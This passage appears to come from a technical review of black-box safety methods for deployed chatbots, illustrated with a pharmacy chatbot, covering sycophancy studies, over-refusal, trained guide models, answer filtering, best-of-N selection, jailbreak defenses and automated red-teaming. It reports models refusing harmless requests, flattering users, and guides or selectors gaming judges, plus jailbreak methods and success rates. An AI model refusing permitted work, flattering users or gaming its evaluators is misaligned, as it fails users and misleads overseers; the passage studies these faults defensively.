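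Their usefulness measure is also loose. Shielded chatbots scored between 99.7% and 114.8% of the original, but a score above 100% means only that the answers moved closer to GPT-4o's. Because the measure compares answers by similarity of meaning, it would detect a chatbot that refused everything, but the score might hardly change if an answer said 50 ml instead of 5 ml. The models also ran at a temperature of zero. Several newer models don't accept that setting, so the same search on them would have to repeat each attack to get a steady score.

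### Flattery, harmful answers and over-refusal

A leaked system prompt seldom hurts anyone directly. Most of the recent work on faults that could do so either tests handwritten prompts or needs more access than a text API provides.

The best evidence on current closed models is about sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users' mistakes or flattering them. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios in which a simulated user presses a doubtful claim over five messages. A judge looked for two faults, giving in to the user and coldly ignoring what the user had said about their feelings or circumstances. With an ordinary system prompt, GPT-6 Astra gave in to the user in 27.4% of the scenarios designed to test for it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. A prompt that put accuracy first cut these rates to 3.1% and 7.4%. But in the scenarios designed to test for coldness, the rate of cold answers rose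 from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra, from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini, and from 1.8% to 12.8% for Claude Fable 5.1.

The researchers then wrote a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, and tested it on four models. Gemini gave in 24.9% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 8.2%. Cold answers were no more common than they had been originally on any of the four models, with at most two failures in 110 scenarios. A search that minimized sycophancy alone would have rejected this prompt in favor of the cold one, which scores better on that measure. The pharmacy will have the same problem if it counts doses but not needless refusals.

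Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the balanced prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, and describe it as a reference point, not a recommended fix. Automating this tuning would be expensive, because testing one prompt on all 500 scenarios takes 2,500 replies from the tested model. Testing 20 prompts would take 50,000, plus calls to the simulated user and the judge. Smaller test sets would save money but add noise, and even with the full set, a rerun moved the sycophancy rate by three to five points. The researchers also advise against using their judge as a reward in training, because a model would learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of the rules, and optimizing prompts against the judge's scores carries the same risk.

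Other results on handwritten prompts are mixed. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), having the model answer as a third person called Andrew made it hold its position under pressure in debates up to 63.8% longer. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), telling models to check their own answers or the user's question improved truthfulness by only 1.6% to 3.6%, while retraining them improved it by 31.9% to 46.4%. The studies used different models and measures, so the size of the gap between their results means little. Together they suggest that the choice of instruction matters a great deal, which is a reason to search for a better one.

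To reduce harmful answers, *Survival of the Safest* (2024) aimed to evolve prompts for both task performance and security, on the grounds that optimizing for performance alone can make a prompt less safe. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) still called prompt optimization against such attacks "an emerging area". Its method inserts optimized embeddings inside the model, which no text API permits. Among the earlier defenses it reviews, Robust Prompt Optimization produces a suffix of ordinary tokens, which a deployer could paste into a request once someone had found it.

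Recent remedies for over-refusal also need deeper access. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, noticed that when a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin a proper answer are usually among its likely next tokens. They compare the token probabilities with and without an extremely cautious system prompt and use the difference to adjust which token the model picks. This lowered refusals of harmless questions by 10.35% on average and left refusals of malicious ones almost unchanged. The method requires token probabilities and control over the next token, so an outsider can't apply it to a model that returns only text. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, retrain the model.

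Deployers sometimes want a model to "forget" something, such as the leaflet for a withdrawn medicine. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) covers two ways to approximate this from outside: using prompts and filters to block or redirect answers, and deleting the material from the chatbot's document store. Both need few resources and are reversible, but neither gives a strong guarantee, because the model's weights still hold whatever it learned in training. *CBD* (2026) needs only API access and uses a filter to divert questions on the unwanted subject before they reach the model. It trains a small probe model and diverts the questions on which the probe behaves differently from an untrained copy. It does not search over prompts.

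### Training a guide

A guide model writes new advice for each question, whereas a single system prompt has to serve every customer. The outsider uses reinforcement learning to train a small open-weight model, placed between the customer and the closed model, to write advice that leads to better answers. During training, the closed model is part of the environment, like the board and the opponent for a program learning chess.

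Let x be the customer's question and z the guide's advice. The guide has weights φ and writes z with probability π_φ(z|x). The closed model then gives the answer y with probability M(y|x, z), and a judge scores it R(y). The average score is

J(φ) = Σ_z π_φ(z|x) Σ_y M(y|x, z) R(y).

Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *ExecTune*, describe the combined system with the same kind of sum. Only π_φ depends on φ, so the derivative passes over M and R and treats them as constants. Because ∇π_φ = π_φ ∇log π_φ, the gradient is itself an average,

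∇J = E[R(y) ∇log π_φ(z|x)],

which the outsider can estimate by sampling. The guide writes some advice, the closed model answers, and the judge scores the answer. The outsider multiplies that score by the gradient of log π_φ, which ordinary backpropagation through the guide supplies. All that this takes from the closed model is an answer in text.

Suppose the guide can write only two pieces of advice about a parent's question, "refer to the pharmacist" and "answer from the leaflet", and chooses each half the time. The closed model answers acceptably 90% of the time after the first and 40% after the second. One weight φ sets the probability of the first, π = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)), so φ starts at 0. For each piece of advice, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to φ is 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The gradient of the expected rate of acceptable answers is therefore 0.5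 × 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.125. A step of size 4 moves φ to 0.5 and raises the probability of advising a referral from 50% to 62%.

This gets around the lack of small steps in text. There is nothing halfway between the two pieces of advice, but the outsider can raise the probability of choosing one of them by as little as they like.

The estimates are noisy, because the closed model may answer well after bad advice or badly after good advice. A common remedy, group relative policy optimization, samples several pieces of advice for the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also considered averaging the scores of several answers for each piece of advice, but found the extra calls too expensive.

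### Advisor Models

Training a guide on 200 examples, with 20 passes and eight pieces of advice per example, takes 200 × 20 × 8 = 32,000 calls to the closed model. Asawa and colleagues estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with a leading model of the time, so they trained their guides, which they call advisors, with cheaper models such as GPT-4.1 mini and then attached them to stronger ones.

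One task was to calculate a person's tax from the filing instructions. The closed model made a first attempt, the advisor commented on it, and the model revised its answer. An untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. Optimizing the prompt with GEPA brought it back only to 58.4%, while training the advisor raised it to 76.8%. The trained advisor also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6% without further training. The test contained 25 tax profiles, so these percentages are rough.

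An advisor trained with one company's model also improved another company's. The advisor, trained with GPT-4o mini to match the length of a review to each reader's taste, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.43 to 0.84 out of 1. The gains are smaller when the advice adds little to what the closed model can already do. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, an advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. Training an advisor did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance on standard mathematics problems.

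One experiment used an open model as the student to measure how much an outsider loses by not having the weights. Training the student directly raised its translation score from 31.2 to 42.4. Using an advisor instead raised it to 39.0, about 70% of that gain. With OpenAI closing its self-serve fine-tuning, an advisor is a useful substitute for a deployer who can host a small model.

### ExecTune

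Lingam and colleagues argue that advice often fails because the closed model can't follow it. Their training therefore starts by collecting advice that works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a problem and its solution, then writes a strategy. The weaker closed model tries to solve the problem using that strategy, and if it fails, Sonnet revises the strategy. The guide, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, learns to imitate the strategies that succeeded.

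Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

R̃ = I × (R + β + γJ − κ·max(0, −ΔR)).

I is 1 if the guide puts its strategy in the required format and 0 otherwise, and R is the score of the final answer. β is a small bonus for a valid format. J is a judge's rating of the strategy, or zero if the strategy gives away the answer. ΔR is the closed model's score with the strategy minus its score without it, so the last term penalizes only advice that makes the answer worse. The constants γ and κ weight J and ΔR.

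The table shows results on grade-school mathematics, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the closed model, and on two sets of programming problems, with the older Claude 3 Haiku.

| System | Mathematics | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained guide alone | 73.39% | 47.47% | 71.39% |
| Closed model alone | 70.89% | 68.69% | 73.17% |
| Closed model with three worked examples | 75.97% | 75.25% | 68.67% |
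| With untrained guide | 73.46% | 72.56% | 79.27% |
| With guide after imitation only | 81.05% | 76.73% | 84.15% |
| With guide trained as in Advisor Models | 84.61% | 79.29% | 79.88% |
| With ExecTune guide | 93.56% | 84.00% | 91.46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 90.90% | 83.33% | 84.15% |

The gain of nearly 23 points in mathematics may not all come from steering. Even before training, the small guide scored higher than Haiku did alone, and it then learned from strategies written by Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model. A trained guide that can solve most of the problems could lay out nearly every step and leave Haiku only the arithmetic. The penalty for giving away the answer limits this but doesn't rule it out. On KodCode, the untrained guide was far weaker than the closed model, so the 15-point gain there is better evidence that a small model can improve a more capable one.

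### Guides and safety

Both studies show that an outsider can use gradient-based training to change what a closed model writes, with access only to its text. Neither study measured harmful answers, sycophancy or over-refusal. Their tasks mostly had answers that a program could check, and nobody was trying to defeat the advice.

The pharmacy could try the same method with a reward based on safety. It might give one point for referring a risky question or properly answering a harmless one, and use ExecTune's ΔR term to penalize advice that makes the chatbot refuse a question it used to answer. The reward would then depend on a judge's safety ratings, which are easier to game than an arithmetic check, and 32,000 rounds of training give the guide many chances to exploit the judge's errors. The guide also receives the customer's message, so a customer can try to manipulate both the guide and the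 closed model.

Finally, the closed model may disregard the advice, since it is only text. ExecTune's instructions explicitly allow the closed model to use its own approach. That is sensible when a bad hint could spoil a calculation, but less so when the advice is to withhold a dose. Asawa and colleagues also tried letting the closed model decide when to call its advisor, but it rarely did. For a safety rule, the pharmacy's own software would have to insert the advice every time and check whether the answer followed it.

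## Choosing and filtering the model's answers

A deployer can also leave the system prompt unchanged and filter or choose among the model's answers, because each answer passes through the deployer's own software before a customer sees it. The software can block an answer, request several and pick one, or take a vote among the answers to slightly altered copies of the question. These methods only require the closed model to return text. An auditor can't use them on the public chatbot.

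### Blocking by threshold

A threshold filter runs a classifier on each answer and replaces the answer with a fixed refusal if the estimated probability of harm reaches a threshold t. Lowering t blocks more harmful answers, but also more harmless ones.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot writes 10,000 answers a day and 1% of them contain a dose. At the chosen threshold, the filter catches 95% of the doses and wrongly blocks 3% of the other answers. Each day it blocks 95 answers that contain doses and 297 harmless ones, and it misses five doses. The classifier is right 97% of the time, but about three-quarters of the answers it blocks are harmless.

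### Keeping the best of several answers

In best-of-N selection, the deployer sends the same question N times, scores the N answers and shows the customer the highest-scoring one. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, this needs no extra training and works with almost any model.

If the judge always ranks a referral above a dose, the customer gets a dose only when all the candidate answers contain one. When the chatbot answers a question with a dose 20% of the time, five independent answers all contain one in 0.03% of cases. When it gives a dose 95% of the time, all five contain one in 77% of cases. Best-of-N therefore works much better for occasional faults than for consistent ones.

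A larger N also makes the judge's errors more likely to affect which answer is chosen. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, as selection gets stronger, the true quality of the chosen answer either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once. If quality peaks, selecting harder beyond that "hacking threshold" makes the answers worse while their scores keep rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found this rise and fall in best-of-N. Its remedy is to lower the score of any answer that differs from the typical answers familiar to the scorer.

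Sampling more answers to a hard question also raises the risk that a bad one passes the filter. If every answer is bad and each has a 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 2% with one answer and 28% with 16. To control this risk, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) uses a series of calibrated thresholds instead of a single fixed one.

### Filter errors that ranking magnifies

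A common method is to filter candidate answers for safety, then rank those that pass by quality. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that the ranking can favor unsafe answers that the filter missed. In the paper's toy example, 39% of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly blocks the other 60%. The quality scorer's errors are five times as large on the unsafe 1%, so a few of those answers get very high scores by chance. When at least one answer passes the filter, the procedure picks an unsafe one 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192, even though the filter is equally accurate in both cases.

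The effect was smaller with real models, and its direction depended on the scorer. Wachi and colleagues took 714 harmful prompts, sampled 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and filtered them with Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier. They used a different classifier to label the chosen answers as safe or unsafe. When a scorer called Beaver ranked the answers that passed the filter, the share of chosen answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With another scorer, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. All the answers that passed the filter were unsafe in only 1.6% of cases, so most of the unsafe choices came from ranking an unsafe answer above a safe one.

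The pharmacy can test for this by also picking, for each test question, a random answer from those that passed the filter. If the top-ranked answers contain more doses than the random ones, the ranking is harmful. Wachi and colleagues also tried a softer rule that limits how strongly the choice can favor high scores. The limit holds for any N, but with Skywork the softer rule picked unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more often than plain best-of-N did.

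### Charging for risk

A deployer can rank answers by r − λc instead of filtering them first, where r is helpfulness, c is estimated harm and λ is the weight given to harm. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a small set of calibration prompts to choose λ so that the average harm just meets a limit. In their model, raising λ never raises the average harm, so a binary search finds the right value.

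For a version of Llama-3.2-3B, λ was 0.6. A lower value broke the limit, and a higher one gave up helpfulness unnecessarily. Best-of-N with this score gave the best balance of the methods that did not change the model's weights, although a model retrained for both helpfulness and safety did better still. When GPT-4o mini judged the answers, changing λ made little difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73), while the two specialized scorers' ratings were nearly independent (0.13).

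Their limit applies to the average over all prompts, so a few terrible answers can hide among many harmless ones.

### Safety Game

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, apply a limit to each prompt separately. The deployer starts with a list of candidate answers and a safe fallback, such as "Please ask the pharmacist." Candidate i has a helpfulness score hᵢ and a risk score sᵢ, and the fallback has scores hₛ and sₛ. The method uses only the differences,

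Mᵢ = hᵢ − hₛ and Δᵢ = sᵢ − sₛ,

so the fallback has a gain of 0 and an extra risk of 0. The deployer then gives each candidate a probability πᵢ by solving

maximize Σᵢ πᵢMᵢ subject to Σᵢ πᵢΔᵢ ≤ T,

where the probabilities are not negative and add up to 1, and T is the risk cap. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves almost instantly when there are only a few candidates. Finally, the deployer draws one answer at random using these probabilities, or returns the fallback if the program has no solution. The name comes from game theory. The model can't tell whether a user means well, so it has to commit to one set of probabilities that works acceptably in either case.

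For example, a customer asks how much medicine to give a child, and the cap on risk is 0.8. Answer A quotes the leaflet's dosing table and has a gain of 3 and a risk of 2. Answer B explains why weight and kidney function matter and refers the customer to the pharmacist. It has a gain of 2 and a risk of 0.5.

Always giving B has a risk of 0.5, which is 0.3 below the cap of 0.8. Moving all the probability from B to A would add 1 to the gain and 1.5 to the risk, so moving 0.3/1.5 = 0.2 of it raises the risk to the cap. The optimum therefore gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. Its risk is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and its gain is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A filter that rejects every answer with a risk above 0.8 allows only B, for a gain of 2.0.

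The method can also allow for errors in the risk scores. If every score is within ε of the truth, lowering the cap from T to T − 2ε guarantees that the true average risk stays within T. The factor of 2 is needed because the candidate's score and the fallback's score can both be wrong. With ε = 0.1, the cap in the example drops to 0.6, which lowers the probability of A to 7% and the gain to 2.07.

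### One customer in five gets the riskier answer

The extra 0.2 of gain comes entirely from sometimes giving A, whose risk is far above the cap. The average risk over many customers stays within the cap, but a parent who receives A is exposed to all of its risk. A user who wants A can also keep asking, and has an 89% chance of getting it at least once in ten independent draws.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest that a deployer who needs repeatable results can fix the random seed or always return the most likely answer. A fixed seed makes the draws repeatable, but some customers still get A. Returning the most likely answer gives B every time, which lowers the gain to 2.0, the same as with the threshold filter. It can also exceed the risk cap. With a cap of 1.7, the optimum gives A with probability 0.8, so a deployer using this method would always return A and take a risk of 2.

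An average cap makes sense for mild harms that add up over many conversations, such as a slightly careless tone. For answers about a child's dose, the pharmacy should first remove every candidate above a fixed risk limit and then run the linear program on the rest. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims for answers that almost always stay within a safety budget, not just on average. But Nguyen and Tran-Thanh describe the method as working on the model's internal state, which an API customer can't reach.

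### Results on 20 settings, and a disputed 81

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested five open-weight models on four benchmarks. They report that their method achieved the best trade-off between safety and helpfulness in 14 of the 20 settings, including two ties. The rival methods ranked the same candidates by likelihood, by the model's own rating of their correctness, or by a combination of the two. In 11 of those 14 settings, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's method used, instead of the hard cap, a smooth penalty that tolerates small overruns.

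The hard cap's three wins came on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 prewritten, human-labeled answers. With Llama-2-7B, the hard cap's expected share of unsafe answers was 5.1%, compared with 27.2% for the best rival. With Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, it was 41.5%, compared with 22.0% for the best rival. The researchers attribute this to that model's poor risk scores. In a separate test on 100 ordinary and borderline requests, Safety Game returned the fallback for three requests, all of which had received a real answer from best-of-N.

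To test the selection rule on its own, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh gave several rules the same Llama Guard risk scores on SORRY-Bench. They report that Safety Game picked an answer that humans had judged safe for 419 of the 440 requests, compared with 338 for the best threshold filter. They explain that the filter often rejects safe answers when Llama Guard's scores are inconclusive, while the linear program can still use them if the rest of the mixture is safe enough.

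Safety Game's lead over the filter may be 27 safe picks rather than 81, because the paper's table of threshold results lists 392 safe picks for the same filter, not 338. The table also gives the filter a lower expected share of unsafe answers, at 10.9% compared with 15.5% for Safety Game. Picking the answer that Llama Guard rated safest produced 436 safe picks, though a judge model found those refusals a little less informative.

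Safety Game's 15.5% is also hard to reconcile with its 419 safe picks, which leave only 21 unsafe ones, or 4.8%. The count probably uses the most likely answer to each request. Drawing answers at random from the mixtures would have given about 68 unsafe ones.

The choice of cap matters even more. The test used T = −2, although the paper's theory assumes a cap of zero or more. A cap below zero requires the mixture to look safer than the fallback, so the fallback itself exceeds the cap. With a cap of zero, Safety Game made 262 safe picks, fewer than the 284 made by a filter with a threshold of 0.5. With a cap of −5, it made 436, with an expected unsafe share of 1.1%. A well-chosen cap can therefore beat all the thresholds tested, but the deployer needs labeled answers to find it.

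### Risk scores from text alone

In the main tests, each model scored its own candidates. It answered one question about whether an answer was helpful and another about whether it was harmful, and the program read the log-probabilities of YES and NO. If these are y and n, the score is

y − log(eʸ + eⁿ),

the logarithm of YES's share of the two. Many closed models don't return these numbers, so despite its "black-box" label, this version of the method needs more than text. Log-probabilities can also be uninformative where they exist. *VERDI* (2026) found that when judges wrote their verdicts in a structured format, at least 99.4% of the token probabilities were above 0.999.

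With a text-only API, the deployer can ask the judge to write its score in its reply. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) has the judge argue for both answers, then give a yes-or-no verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. The evidence on stated confidence is mixed. On 490 answer pairs, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 27 for probabilities derived from log-probabilities. But on questions with compound answer options, *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) reports an average score of 44.3 with stated confidence, 67.8 with token probabilities and 68.6 with repeated sampling.

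Repeated sampling means asking the same yes-or-no question many times and using the share of YES answers. Asking both questions 20 times for each of five candidates and the fallback would add 240 queries to each customer's message. If all 20 answers to a question are NO, the share is zero. Zero has no logarithm, so the deployer has to adjust the score.

Even when the scores are exact, averaging their logarithms can understate the chance of harm, because a very safe answer can offset a dangerous one. Suppose a mixture gives two answers equally often, one with a 50% chance of being harmful and the other with a 0.1% chance. The overall chance of harm is about 25%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 2.2%. A deployer who wants to limit the actual chance of harm should use plain probabilities in the linear program, which also avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

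Running a separate classifier, as in the Llama Guard test, is often the best option. The deployer has the classifier's weights and can read its exact probabilities, regardless of what the closed model's API returns. To catch wrong doses, the pharmacy would need to train its own classifier on answers that its pharmacists have labeled.

### Voting over altered copies

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. Some jailbreaks end in a string of odd characters found by automated search. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing a tenth of the characters could cut the success rate of these jailbreaks to below 1%. Their defense makes several copies of each incoming prompt, randomly changes some characters in each copy, and sends them all to the model. A judge labels each answer as jailbroken or safe, and the customer gets one from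 the larger group, or a safe one if there is a tie.

If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability α, independently of the others, the vote succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, an α of 80% gives a 99.4% chance of success, while an α of 40% gives 37%. Voting strengthens a defense that usually works and slightly weakens one that usually fails.

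Changing characters also damages ordinary questions. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore repair each altered copy before sending it, for example by correcting its spelling, paraphrasing it or translating it. A small trained network chooses the repair. The table shows their results on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older closed model. PAIR uses a language model to write and refine jailbreaks, and in the adaptive test it attacked the defended system directly. AutoDAN-Turbo combines several attack strategies. Erase-and-Check looks for attacks by examining parts of the prompt and doesn't use voting.

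| Defense | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Adaptive PAIR success | Ordinary instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 64% | – | 63.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | 8% | 40% | 10% | 47.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 34% | 56% | 40% | 44.0% |
| Disrupt and repair | 12% | 31% | 16% | 61.2% |

The repair step preserved nearly all of the model's ability to follow instructions, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded almost a third of the time. The "guarantee" in the paper's title is conditional. Lin and colleagues prove that a vote succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if α is at least ½ + √(log(1/ε)/2N). For ten copies and a 99% success rate, their formula requires an α of 98%, although an exact calculation shows that 80% is enough. More importantly, a deployer can't know α for an attack it has never seen. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) allows attacks to sometimes survive the changes,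 but still assumes the attacker can't adapt to the altered copies during the vote.

Voting is less useful against the pharmacy's original fault. A parent's plain question doesn't depend on exact wording, so if the chatbot usually answers it with a dose, it will probably answer the altered copies with doses too. Random changes could also turn 5 mg into 8 mg, and a repair step can't recover the number the parent typed.

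### Tuning prompts and filters together

A deployer can treat all these choices as settings and search over them automatically. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, put four optional safety instructions and a threshold filter around Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, without changing its weights. Switching each instruction on or off gives 16 system prompts, and pairing each prompt with three filter modes (off, a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8) gives 48 combinations. A grid search tested every combination on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts, which took 7,200 runs.

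Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings by trial, then searched the same 48 for the lowest value of

0.4 × malware success + 0.4 × jailbreak success + 0.1 × harmless prompts with flagged answers + 0.1 × delay,

with every term rescaled to be comparable. It ran 24 trials on ten prompts of each kind, or 720 runs, a tenth of the grid's total. Retesting the best five settings on all 150 prompts took another 750, so the whole procedure used about a fifth as many runs as the grid. Abdulkadir reports that the winner matched or slightly improved on the grid's best settings.

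Optuna had enough trials to cover half of the settings, so this doesn't show that it searches well. Picking 24 different settings at random would include at least one of the best five 97.5% of the time. The success rates are also noisy, because with only ten prompts a single answer changes a rate by 10 percentage points.

None of the settings stopped the jailbreaks. Their measured success rate was 98% with no safeguards, and the lowest rate in the published grid was 88%. But these figures are hard to interpret because the same classifier was both the filter and the judge. The 0.5 filter replaced with a fixed refusal every answer that the classifier scored at 0.5 or above. If the judge used the same cutoff, the answers still counted as successes were refusals that the classifier flagged, perhaps because it reads the question along with the answer.

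The objective also doesn't penalize needless refusals, because a harmless prompt counts against a setting only if the classifier flags the answer as harmful. The pharmacy would have to add a penalty for them, as in its search for a better system prompt.

The pharmacy could also save queries by reusing stored answers, even without a search rule. A filter acts only after the model has answered, so one set of answers for each system prompt is enough to test every threshold. Abdulkadir's full grid would then have needed 2,400 model calls instead of 7,200, and testing more thresholds would have added no calls.

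## Searching for failures by automated queries

Automated red-teaming looks for faults so that a deployer can patch them. It runs the same loop as the prompt search but with the objective reversed, keeping the customer messages that lead to the worst answers. It needs only the closed model's text output, so an auditor can run it too.

### Why finding a failure is easier than fixing one

A tester can show that the pharmacy's chatbot has a fault by finding one question that it answers with a dose, if a pharmacist confirms that the answer is dangerous. A patch, however, has to work for every question a customer might ask, and no number of passed tests proves that it does.

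*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. Claude Haiku 4.5 often answered that 2 + 5 does not equal 7, although it could clearly add the numbers. The researchers asked the question in nearly 60 wordings, 20 times each. The model gave this wrong answer every time the question began "Is it correct that" and never when it began "Is it true that". One wording that triggers the error is enough to show the fault, but a deployer who tested a fix only with "Is it true that" would conclude that the fix had worked even if it had not.

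A judge's mistakes also do less damage in red-teaming than in testing a patch. In red-teaming, if the judge flags a harmless answer, a pharmacist reads it and throws it out. When the pharmacy is testing a patch, an answer containing a dose that the judge fails to notice counts as a success, and probably nobody reads it again.

The tester's advantage applies only to failures that the search can reach. A search that finds nothing may have tried the wrong queries or stopped too early.

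### Machine-written questions

Writing test questions by hand is expensive, which limits their number and variety. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for another and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. They found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion weights. Their methods ranged from asking a model for questions to training it by reinforcement learning, and produced questions of varying diversity and difficulty.

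Sending every question is wasteful, because the answers to the first thousand give some idea of which others are likely to fail. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, used those answers to choose what to send next. They started with a large pool of possible messages and tried to maximize

f(u) − λg(u),

where f(u) is the judge's score for the answer to message u, with anything above zero counting as a failure. g(u) measures how much the wording of u overlaps with that of the failures already found, and λ sets the penalty for repetition. As in the Bayesian search over prompts, a statistical model predicts f for each untested message, here from the scores of similar messages. To measure similarity, the tester computes embeddings of the messages with a separate open model, so the method doesn't need embeddings from the closed one.

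The search favors messages with a high expected improvement, which is the average amount by which their score would exceed the target, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose λ is zero and the target is the failure line at zero. The model predicts a score of −0.1 for message A, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and −0.3 for message B, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A's predicted score is closer to the failure line, but its expected improvement is only about 0.008, while B's is about 0.084. The search therefore tries B, whose score is so uncertain that it could be a clear failure.

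With 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B, an open chatbot, random picks from a pool of a million messages produced offensive replies 0.8% of the time. Bayesian selection raised this to 10.3%, and letting the search also replace words in the messages raised it to 39.1%. Two chatbots based on GPT-3.5, a closed model, each received 5,000 queries. The search with word replacement succeeded 82.8% of the time on one, compared with 35.5% for random picks, and 64.2% on the other, compared with 10.7%.

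A much simpler method did nearly as well in one of these tests. Sending the first GPT-3.5 chatbot the 5,000 most offensive messages in the pool succeeded 85.4% of the time, slightly more often than the search with word replacement. Rude messages get rude replies, and an optimizer is hardly needed to find rude messages. Lee and colleagues therefore ran another test on BlenderBot with the offensive messages removed. Choosing the most offensive remaining messages succeeded 3.1% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the best version of their search. This result is more relevant to the pharmacy because its dangerous questions come from polite parents.

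### Rewarding variety

A search that only maximizes harm can keep finding the same fault in different words, which is little help to someone trying to fix the faults. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) has a model write the questions and rewards it for trying something new. In a comparison with human testers, no tester wrote a question whose answer the toxicity classifier rated above 0.5.

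The comparison may be unfair to the humans, because some of the machine's successes look like classifier errors. In one of the study's examples, a Llama 2 chat model said that cats can't be friends with humans because cats aren't sentient, and the classifier gave this reply a 98.7% probability of being toxic. A search that makes thousands of attempts will find mistakes like this, while a person trying to provoke something offensive probably won't.

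*PersonaTeaming* (2025) varies its questions by writing them from the point of view of invented people, such as a political strategist or a stay-at-home mother. Expert red-teamer personas succeeded in 16% of attempts, about 45% more often than an existing method, and their questions were more varied. Ordinary-user personas also produced more varied questions but succeeded less often than the existing method. The pharmacy might still prefer them, since they are more likely to resemble its customers.

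### Searching over features of ordinary questions

Some recent methods search over descriptions of questions instead of their exact wording. SURF, the tool that Murray and colleagues used to find unintended behavior, starts with a large list of features such as "the query is in Russian" or "the query restricts the answer's format". It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw up to five features and have a language model write a question that has all of them. Do this 360 times.
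2. Send the questions to the closed model, and have a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 against a written description of the fault.
3. Keep the highest-scoring questions from all rounds so far.
4. Give each feature a weight equal to the total score of the kept questions that have it, and use these weights for the next draw.

Suppose the pharmacy has kept three questions with scores of 90, 80 and 30. If the first two give a child's weight and only the third mentions a brand name, these features get weights of 170 and 30. The next round is nearly six times as likely to draw the child's weight as a brand name.

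A typical search runs this loop 15 times in parallel, for 5 to 15 rounds each. At 360 questions per round, finding examples of one fault in one model takes 27,000 to 81,000 queries, plus the calls to the question writer and the judge.

The researchers searched for five faults in closed models from late 2025. The table shows the share of the 75 final questions from each search that produced the fault.

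| Fault | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Ignoring the user's distress or other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% |
| Needless code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% |
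| Needless mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% |

The 100% for GPT-5.1 means that all 75 questions from the search led to needless refusals. It doesn't measure how often GPT-5.1 refuses ordinary customers. The 1% for Opus 4.5 could mean that such refusals are rare or that the search didn't find them. In one failure, Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request, apparently because it contained words like "invoice" and "voucher".

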